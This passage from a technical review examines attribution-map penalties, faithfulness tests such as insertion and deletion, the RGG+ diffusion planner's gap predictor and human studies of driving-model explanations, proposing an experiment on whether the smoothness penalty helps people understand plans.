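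These results are less reliable than those on birds because each of the four test groups has only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. Even 56% is a poor score for a yes-or-no question. The penalty may have removed much of the reliance on the drain, but the fixed image network and the small training set limited how well the classifier could recognise the disease.

### A penalty that vanishes when the model fits

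Some penalties use the slope of the training loss instead of the slope of the output. Fel and colleagues show why this can fail for a linear score with a squared loss. Let k be the slope of the score s along the cue's direction, and y the correct answer. The loss is (s − y)², and its slope along the cue is 2(s − y)k. The penalty is the average square of this,

4k² · average of (s − y)².

If the model fits the training data exactly, the average error is zero and so is the penalty, however large k is.

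In the confounded bird example, the background cue is +1 for water and −1 for land. A model that copies the background (k = 1) and a model that reads only the bird (k = 0) both fit every label. The loss-slope penalty is zero for both, so it does not favour the second. A penalty on the output's slope is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. If at least one of the best-fitting linear models ignores the cue, adding the output-slope penalty selects such a model for any positive λ.

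Classifiers trained on probabilities have a milder form of the problem. If a two-class model gives the correct class probability p, the slope of the usual loss with respect to the score has size 1 − p. At p = 0.99 the slope is 0.01, so the penalty nearly disappears once the model is confident, even if its confidence comes entirely from the background.

Fel and colleagues count the penalty of Ross and colleagues among those that use the loss. But the formula in the original paper adds up the log-probabilities of all the classes and doesn't use the correct label. With two classes, its slope with respect to the score is 1 − 2p, so it stays steep for confident predictions (−0.98 at p = 0.99) and vanishes at p = 0.5. The objection applies to penalties on the gradient of the actual training loss, so anyone who implements one should check which version the code contains.

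### Less sensitive to the cue, or to everything

Even a direct measurement of reliance on a misleading cue needs to be compared with reliance on the inputs that matter. If a penalised network's output responds ten times less to both, its relative reliance on the cue has not changed.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports both numbers for several training methods. The table shows the average change in output when the misleading features vary, followed by the average change when the relevant features vary, with the first divided by the second in brackets. R³ is a gradient penalty in the style of Ross and colleagues, and Cert-R⁴ is a stricter variant introduced in the paper.

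| | Ordinary training | R³ | Cert-R⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with decoys | 497 / 332 (1.50) | 4.35 / 7.7 (0.56) | 0.93 / 39.4 (0.02) |
| Skin images with decoys | 6,742 / 7,919 (0.85) | 5,763 / 5,812 (0.99) | 1.3 / 454 (0.003) |
| Skin images with natural patches | 0.423 / 0.45 (0.94) | 0.0017 / 0.002 (0.84) | 0.90 / 1.07 (0.84) |
| Plant images | 4,011 / 4,411 (0.91) | 4,520 / 4,657 (0.97) | 89 / 98 (0.91) |

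On the digits, R³ made the output 114 times less sensitive to the decoys but also 43 times less sensitive to the digits themselves, so sensitivity to the decoys relative to the digits fell by a factor of only about 2.7. On the skin images with natural patches, it reduced both sensitivities by a factor of more than 200 and left their ratio almost unchanged. On the plant images, it slightly increased both.

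On the plant images, Cert-R⁴ reduces the first number from 4,011 to 89, but the ratio stays at 0.91, so there is no sign that the network shifted its reliance towards the relevant features. It produced a large relative shift only on the two datasets with planted decoys. The ratio is a limited measure because it depends on how strongly one varies each kind of feature, but this matters less when comparing methods on the same dataset.

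### Maps that agree with each other

Some penalties require the map to move with the image, without specifying a cue. Flipping a photograph left to right should also flip its map. The reasoning is that a network that uses the same part of the object in both versions should have matching maps.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, object that matching maps don't show matching evidence unless the maps are faithful, and that Grad-CAM often isn't. Its averaging step makes a counterexample easy to construct. Take one channel with four positions:

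| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image, value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Original image, slope | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Original image, Grad-CAM | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Flipped image, value | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Flipped image, slope | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipped image, Grad-CAM | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two maps are exact mirror images, so a consistency penalty is zero. But in both versions the output responds only to position 2, which holds different content after the flip. The network therefore relies on a different part of the object in each version, and the averaged slope of 0.5 doesn't show this.

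Jiao and colleagues therefore replaced the gradient-based map with a search. They divide an image into regions and add them one at a time to a black image, each time picking the region that most supports the network's prediction, taking into account how little support would remain in the rest of the original. They stop when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. The training loss then requires the corresponding regions of a flipped or otherwise transformed copy to rank first, in the same order. Only confident, correct predictions with a compact set of regions contribute to this loss.

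#### Insertion and deletion

Jiao and colleagues checked faithfulness with two common tests. The insertion test starts from a blank image, adds regions from the map's highest score to its lowest, and records the network's score for the predicted class after each addition. If the network's scores with zero to four regions are 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their average is 0.66. A map that ranked the useful regions later might give 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.40. The deletion test starts from the full image and removes regions in the same order, so a lower average is better.

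The table gives their results for ViT-B, a medium-sized image transformer, on 100 classes of photographs. GC and CGC are earlier methods that train models to produce consistent gradient-based maps. "Stability" is the overlap between the regions selected before and after a flip, with a deduction for very large regions.

| | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
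| GC | 91.9% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| CGC | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| Search-based penalty | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

GC and CGC did not change stability, which fits the argument that making a model's maps consistent need not make the evidence it uses consistent. However, the comparison doesn't test Grad-CAM, which the original methods used on convolutional networks. For these transformers, Jiao and colleagues replaced it with Grad-ECLIP, another gradient-based method. They also don't report how consistent the Grad-ECLIP maps became, so GC and CGC may not have made the maps more consistent.

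The search-based penalty's gains come partly from overlap between its training and its evaluation. Jiao and colleagues produced the rankings for all three measures with the same search they used in training, and the insertion and deletion curves track two of the three quantities in its objective. In an independent check of how well Grad-ECLIP's maps fell on the labelled object, one measure for ViT-B rose from 0.740 to 0.750 and the other fell from 0.866 to 0.864.

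Insertion and deletion scores also depend on both the map and the network, so they compare maps only when the network is fixed. A network that reaches high confidence from a small part of an image gets a better insertion score from the same ranking of regions. If a new network scores better than the old one, it may need less of the image, which is a change in behaviour but doesn't necessarily mean that it uses better evidence.

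Accuracy doesn't have this problem, and the differences in accuracy are small. On the full set of 1,000 classes, ViT-B scored 82.15% with ordinary fine-tuning, 82.51% with GC, 82.50% with CGC and 82.58% with the search-based penalty. On photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, it scored 36.6%, 38.8%, 39.1% and 40.9%, so CGC achieved more than half of the search-based penalty's gain. For two convolutional networks, accuracy on cropped, rotated, stretched and shrunken images rose by an average of 0.55 and 0.33 points, while accuracy on normal images fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points.

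None of these penalties would detect a shortcut that the network uses consistently. If a watermark identifies the class, flipping the photograph also flips the watermark, and a network that relies on it in both versions is using the same evidence each time.

### Penalties with uneven effects

Bin Zaqy and Bent also tried a training penalty for networks that output a vector and use only its direction. One such network estimates the time of day from a photograph of a plant. It outputs a two-number vector whose direction gives the time on a 24-hour clock. The penalty is the share of the squared output gradient that concerns the vector's length, so it should make the network less sensitive to things that can't affect the answer.

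To test the maps, they deleted the 100 pixels with the highest positive scores one at a time and counted how often the predicted time moved in the direction the map implied, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| | No penalty | Weak penalty (λ = 0.1) | Strong penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 48.7% | 74.0% | 41.8% |
| ResNet50 | 48.8% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| Image transformer | 54.1% | 50.0% | No usable map |

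With the strong penalty, the transformer stayed accurate, but its map was so degenerate that Bin Zaqy and Bent could not calculate the score. On ResNet18, the weak penalty seems to have helped and the strong one to have hurt. But they trained each network only once, and another ResNet18 without any penalty scored 66.1%. A 17-point difference between two unpenalised networks makes most of the table hard to interpret, and they treat the table as only suggestive.

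They tested accuracy more thoroughly, with ten runs of ResNet18 per setting. The average error was 1.021 hours without the penalty and 1.019 hours with the weak one. But in a separate set of runs, the weak penalty only lowered the share of the gradient that concerns length from 20.0% to 16.7%.

Bin Zaqy and Bent's work also shows that one can't tell from a deletion score alone whether a map matches what the model relies on. On 100 plant images, they compared maps of different output numbers by how far the predicted time moved when they deleted high-scoring pixels. The average shift was 2.9 hours with the map of a single raw coordinate and 1.6 hours with the map of the predicted time itself. A larger shift is usually taken to mean a better map, so by this test the map of the wrong number is better. Bin Zaqy and Bent don't conclude that the test is broken. A gradient describes small changes,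 while deleting many pixels is a large change, and blacked-out pixels can have effects of their own.

The same photographs contain a possible shortcut. The researchers had cut each plant out of its background, and the outline may vary with the camera angle and so with the time of day. Between 25% and 39% of the attribution fell near the outline. When they softened the edges and retrained, the error didn't get worse (1.29 hours against 1.41, one run each), so a network can do the task without sharp edges, but the original network could still have been using them. Testing the original network on softened images would have checked this more directly, although softening also blurs the real edges of the leaves.

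### When reliance changes

The bird experiment worked under favourable conditions. Fel and colleagues knew the cue and could vary it alone, so they could measure its whole effect on the network's internal values. The penalty stayed positive as long as the score depended on the direction of that effect. The network could also fit the labels by using the bird itself, through features that DINOv2 had already learned. Decoys planted in a known corner of a digit image are similarly easy to isolate.

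Each failure lacks at least one of these conditions. In the two-copy example, the penalty covers only part of the cue. In the pneumonia task, the direction of the X-ray affects the same pixels as the disease, so no mask can separate them. On the plant images in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, sensitivity to the misleading and relevant features rose and fell together. This could happen if the network can't easily tell them apart, though the figures don't establish the reason.

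A faithful map helps but isn't enough to show whether the network's reliance on a cue has changed. In the two-copy example, the map is perfectly faithful throughout, yet the network keeps using speed. To test for a change, a person has to vary the cue in every form the network receives and compare the network's response with its response to changes in something relevant.

A sampling-time penalty can't change how much a network relies on each input, because that depends on the weights, which the penalty leaves fixed. In the two-copy example, the penalty would lower the velocity entry of the current plan but leave the weights at 2 and 2. The plan's velocity would then no longer match its change in position, and the denoiser would have to correct the mismatch.

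The higher maze score of RGG+ is therefore not evidence that the gap predictor relies on better inputs. Changing what the predictor relies on would require retraining it with the penalty in its own training loss. One could then give the old and new predictors the same pairs of plans, with the plans in each pair differing only in one fault or one suspected cue, and compare how much each predictor's estimate changes within a pair.

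## Whether the decisions become easier to understand

The smoothness penalty does not change the gap predictor's weights, but it could still make the planner easier to follow, for example by producing plans whose faults are easier to see. Whether it does depends on what "more interpretable" means. If it means the attribution map looks simpler, one can calculate a measure of simplicity from the map, such as its total variation. If it means the map is more faithful, one has to change the plan and see how the output responds. If it means people with the map can better predict or correct what the planner does, one has to run a study with people.

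Even whether a map is simple depends on the definition. Lee and colleagues treat a smooth map as simple. In *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models via Simplified Objectification Constraints*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) call a map simple when a few objects stand out from the rest. They trained driving networks with a loss equal to minus the standard deviation of the objects' importance scores, which rewards spread-out scores. The scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 have a total variation of 0 and a standard deviation of 0, while 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A smoothness penalty therefore favours the first set, and Zhang and colleagues' loss favours the second.

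### What the planner's maps highlight

Lee and colleagues say that their method makes the planner explainable, but they credit the gap predictor, not the penalty: "Training the gap predictor enables the diffusion planner to have explainability." Their evidence is a set of maps that mark in red the steps that contribute most to a high estimated gap. In the maze, the red steps are wall crossings and abrupt turns. In one block-stacking plan, the arm destroys the tower while placing the last block, and the map highlights the moves that destroy it. In another, the robot has to stack blocks in a set order and fails to stack one, and the map highlights the stacking moves. In successful plans, neither picking up blocks nor stacking them stands out.

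The comparison with successful plans is the most useful part of this evidence, because a map that highlighted every stacking move would look right on a failed plan but would highlight the same moves in a successful one.

The estimate measures infeasibility, so a sound plan should have little to highlight. For the same reason, the map can't show why the arm chose a particular block or the ball took a particular route, and at best it helps someone find a fault. Comparing plans requires a common colour scale, because if each map is scaled to its own highest score, something will be red in every plan.

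The pictures don't establish that the maps are faithful. Lee and colleagues don't count how often the reddest step is the faulty one, or repair the highlighted steps to see whether the estimate falls. Studies of deep reinforcement learning agents typically map a few decisions of a single agent and interpret them visually, according to the literature review in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

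Lee and colleagues also don't compare maps with and without the penalty, so there is no direct evidence that the maps became simpler. The penalty doesn't change the map of any given plan, so the comparison would need pairs of plans generated from the same start, goal and random noise, one with the penalty and one without.

How much the maps explain about the planner depends on whether the gap predictor guided the plan. In plain Diffuser, the predictor plays no part in generating the plan. With guidance, its gradient changes the plan at every denoising step, so the predictor is one cause of the result. But a map of the finished plan shows only what still raises the estimated gap, not what shaped the plan during denoising. The maps are also indirectly linked to the denoiser, because the gap measures how much the denoiser would change the plan. If the predictor is accurate and the map is faithful,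 the map shows which steps make the denoiser likely to change the plan, though not why it produced those steps.

Lee and colleagues did not run tests with people. In the maze, an attribution map may add little for a human reader, who can already see the path go through the wall. It can help more when the fault is hard to see, such as an action that doesn't match the movement it should cause.

### Whether a smooth map could hide the faulty step

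Lee and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a very high score on a single transition is probably an outlier, but when they present the pictures, they treat high scores as signs of real faults. If the penalty removes isolated peaks, it might remove the signs of faults that a reader is looking for.

The earlier example of a predictor that sums the squares of three jumps shows how this could happen. For jumps of 1, 3 and 1, the DeepLIFT map is 1, 9, 1. Suppose any jump longer than 2 goes through a wall. One step of guidance with the penalty changes the jumps to 1.04, 2.58 and 1.04, and the map to about 1.1, 6.7, 1.1. The path still crosses the wall, but the spike in the middle of the map is about six times as high as its neighbours instead of nine. Stronger guidance without the penalty can shorten the middle jump by the same amount, but the spike stays nine times as high because all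 three jumps shrink in proportion.

A flat map doesn't guarantee a sound plan either. With jumps of 3, 3 and 3, the map is 9, 9, 9 and its total variation is zero, although the path crosses a wall three times. The gap estimate would still be high, so a reader should see it alongside the map.

The best reply is that the penalty changes the plan, not how the predictor scores it. In the example, the spike falls because the jump itself got shorter. If further steps bring the jump below 2, the crossing is gone, so no fault remains hidden. Anyone can still see the original fault by generating a plan without the penalty and mapping it with the same predictor. A training penalty on the predictor would be riskier, because it could flatten the spike without changing the crossing.

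This reply works for a single plan, but the maps could still become less useful across many plans. Suppose that the map has a visible spike at the fault in 80 of 100 faulty plans, and that the penalty repairs 60 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20. The planner is safer because only 35 faulty plans remain, but the map shows the fault in just 20 of them, or 57% instead of 80%. Nobody has measured whether this happens with RGG+.

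### Maps that predict planning errors

A better test of whether maps reveal faults is to predict errors from them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* for three driving planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, which take images from six cameras and output the car's future path. These maps explain the planner's own output, unlike the gap predictor's maps.

The method divides the images into small regions and looks for a set S that is enough to produce the path and that the planner can't do without. The score of a set is

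F(S) = −λ₁‖path from S alone − original path‖ + λ₂‖path without S − original path‖,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. Starting with nothing, the search repeatedly adds whichever region raises F the most, and the size of the rise becomes that region's attribution score. To save time, it ranks groups of neighbouring regions first and then the regions within each group.

Yang and colleagues reduced each map to three numbers. Entropy measures how evenly the attribution is spread over all the pixels. Spatial variance measures how far it is spread within each image. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally it is divided between the cameras. They then fitted simple regression models to predict from these numbers how far the planned path lies from the human driver's and whether it runs into an object. The table shows the results on scenes not used for fitting. A collision AUC of 0.5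 is no better than chance.

| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with path error, from maps | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Collision AUC, from maps | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Collision AUC, from the number and layout of objects | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Collision AUC, from both | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The maps clearly contain information about errors beyond how crowded the scene is. When Yang and colleagues flagged the riskiest tenth of the plans, they caught 40% to 42% of the plans with the largest path errors, compared with 10% for random flagging. Most of the flagged plans, however, were not among those with the largest path errors.

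Path error is a debatable measure of risk, since a safe path that differs from the human driver's also counts as an error. The car's current speed alone had a 0.40 correlation with UniAD's path error, higher than the maps did. Adding the maps to speed and nine other facts about the scene raised the AUC for predicting UniAD's collisions from 0.69 to 0.79. All of these tests use recorded scenes, so the planners never drove the car.

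The maps also predicted collisions when Yang and colleagues replaced their search with RISE, which hides random parts of the images. The AUCs with RISE were 0.64, 0.65 and 0.73, compared with about 0.77 for all three planners with their own method. Their own method takes 174 to 1,270 seconds per sample, so it is still too slow to give warnings in a moving car.

This doesn't clearly support smoothing. Yang and colleagues expected risky plans to have concentrated maps, but they adjusted the sign of every association so that larger values mean more risk, which leaves it unclear whether the risky plans actually had them. Even if they did, making a map less concentrated might not make the plan safer. It could also remove the warning, because if a penalty gives every plan a similar map, the map's shape no longer distinguishes good plans from bad.

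### What people get from explanations

A regression model can use attribution maps that people can't, so studies with people are necessary. But many such studies measure whether people like an explanation, rather than whether it helps them understand the decision.

Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured both how drivers rated explanation maps and how faithful the maps were to the networks. The networks judge from two video frames whether a car can accelerate, steer left or steer right. Five licensed drivers rated the maps from 1 to 5, with at least three rating each map. To measure faithfulness, the researchers covered the parts of the image that the map scored highest and recorded how similar the network's answers remained. Lower similarity indicates a more faithful map.

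| | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Gradient saliency | Masking whole objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18, rating | 3.25 | 3.31 | 3.43 | 4.20 |
| LRCN-18, similarity | 41.1 | 32.0 | 44.3 | 30.9 |
| LRCN-50, rating | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.99 | 3.52 |
| LRCN-50, similarity | 47.3 | 42.2 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| 3D-CNN, rating | 3.20 | 3.17 | 3.24 | 3.82 |
| 3D-CNN, similarity | 38.6 | 39.0 | 39.4 | 33.4 |

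Maps that score whole objects had the highest ratings and were the most faithful, although the faithfulness test favours them because it closely resembles how they are made. Among the other three methods, gradient saliency was rated highest for every network but was the least faithful for two of the networks. With only five raters, the differences in rating are too small to establish an order, but the raters showed no sign of preferring the more faithful maps.

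Zhang and colleagues also showed the drivers only the highlighted parts of each scene and asked which actions were possible. This comes closer to a test of understanding, but it measures whether the map highlights what a person needs to drive. A map that faithfully showed a network relying on the wrong cue would do badly.

A more worrying possibility is that a map makes a wrong prediction look convincing. In their study of maps in which a few objects stand out, Zhang and colleagues divided the average rating of maps for wrong predictions by the average for correct ones and called the result the deceptive level. The five drivers who rated the maps did not know what the network had predicted. The network trained to separate the objects' scores had a lower deceptive level than the three networks without that loss. The researchers argue that when a map highlights many objects, people can notice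 the one they expect and overlook the one that caused the error. A smooth map of a plan could have the same problem if it spreads the highlighting over 20 steps and only one is at fault.

However, because the deceptive level is a ratio, it can fall even when wrong predictions look as convincing as before. If their rating stays at 3 while the rating for correct predictions rises from 3 to 4, the deceptive level falls from 1 to 0.75. Maps for correct predictions did receive better ratings with the new loss, which could explain part of the improvement.

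A planner can also be explained through named concepts instead of attribution maps. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced CW-Net, which explains a car's planner this way and gives each concept a probability. They conclude that such explanations improve people's mental models of the car, meaning their ideas of how it makes decisions. This is more direct evidence about understanding than a satisfaction rating, but it doesn't show that an attribution map would help in the same way.

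MIT News reported the study's publication in *Nature* in September 2026 and said the system helps people predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* lists some limits: the researchers tested few scenarios and one type of planner, the concept labels were sometimes wrong, and drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

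In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants correctly predicted the behaviour of a team of agents more often with the paper's explanations than with a baseline. Those explanations describe which tasks the agents will complete and under what conditions, so the result doesn't directly apply to a coloured map of a plan.

### An experiment on a penalised planner

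Researchers could test whether the smoothness penalty helps people understand plans. They would generate plans for the same tasks with RGG, RGG+, and RGG at a higher guidance strength. The higher-strength version serves as a comparison because the penalty may work partly by pushing harder on the worst steps. Block stacking would be a better task than the maze, as long as the chosen faults aren't visually obvious. The researchers would first run every plan to learn whether it fails and at which step.

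Each participant would then see plans with no map, with the correct map, or with a decoy, such as the map of another plan. The decoy matters because any map may make people look more carefully or feel more confident. Participants would say whether each plan will fail, and where, and then try to correct it. Several recent studies offer models for these measurements:

- *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tests whether people can predict a robot's actions in environments they haven't seen.
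- *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a real robot arm to test whether explanations lead people to give better corrective demonstrations.
- *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigns 70 people to receive explanations or not, and treats recognising the cause of a failure as a separate outcome from satisfaction and trust.

If 95% of RGG+ plans succeed, someone who always answers "success" will be right 95% of the time without understanding anything. The researchers should therefore use equal numbers of successful and failed plans from each version of the planner. They should also report how many faults each version produces and how many of them its maps reveal, because the faults that remain despite the penalty may be the hardest to see.

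The same plans could be used to test faithfulness against a random control, as in *D'BEAST* (2026), which explains a simulated driving agent's decision by identifying the bad experiences behind it. In all 47 decisions tested, removing a selected group of bad experiences changed the agent's choice, while removing the same number of others at random never did. A similar test for plans would repair the highlighted steps in one copy of a plan and an equal number of random steps in another, then compare how far the estimated gap falls and whether the plan now works.

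The study would have to be much larger than five people. Detecting a rise in correct answers from 60% to 70%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 350 independent answers per group. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so more are needed in practice. If each person judges 20 plans and those answers have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 1,000 answers, or roughly 50 people. Testing whether the map helps ten points more with RGG+ than with RGG takes about twice as many people per group if different people judge each version.

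If the correct map improves people's judgments over the decoy by the same amount for RGG and RGG+, the maps are helpful but the penalty doesn't make them more so. If people judge RGG+ plans more accurately even without a map, the penalty has made the plans easier to judge, unless stronger guidance has the same effect. A penalty used to train the gap predictor itself would be simpler to test, because everyone could judge the same plans, with maps from either the original or the retrained predictor.
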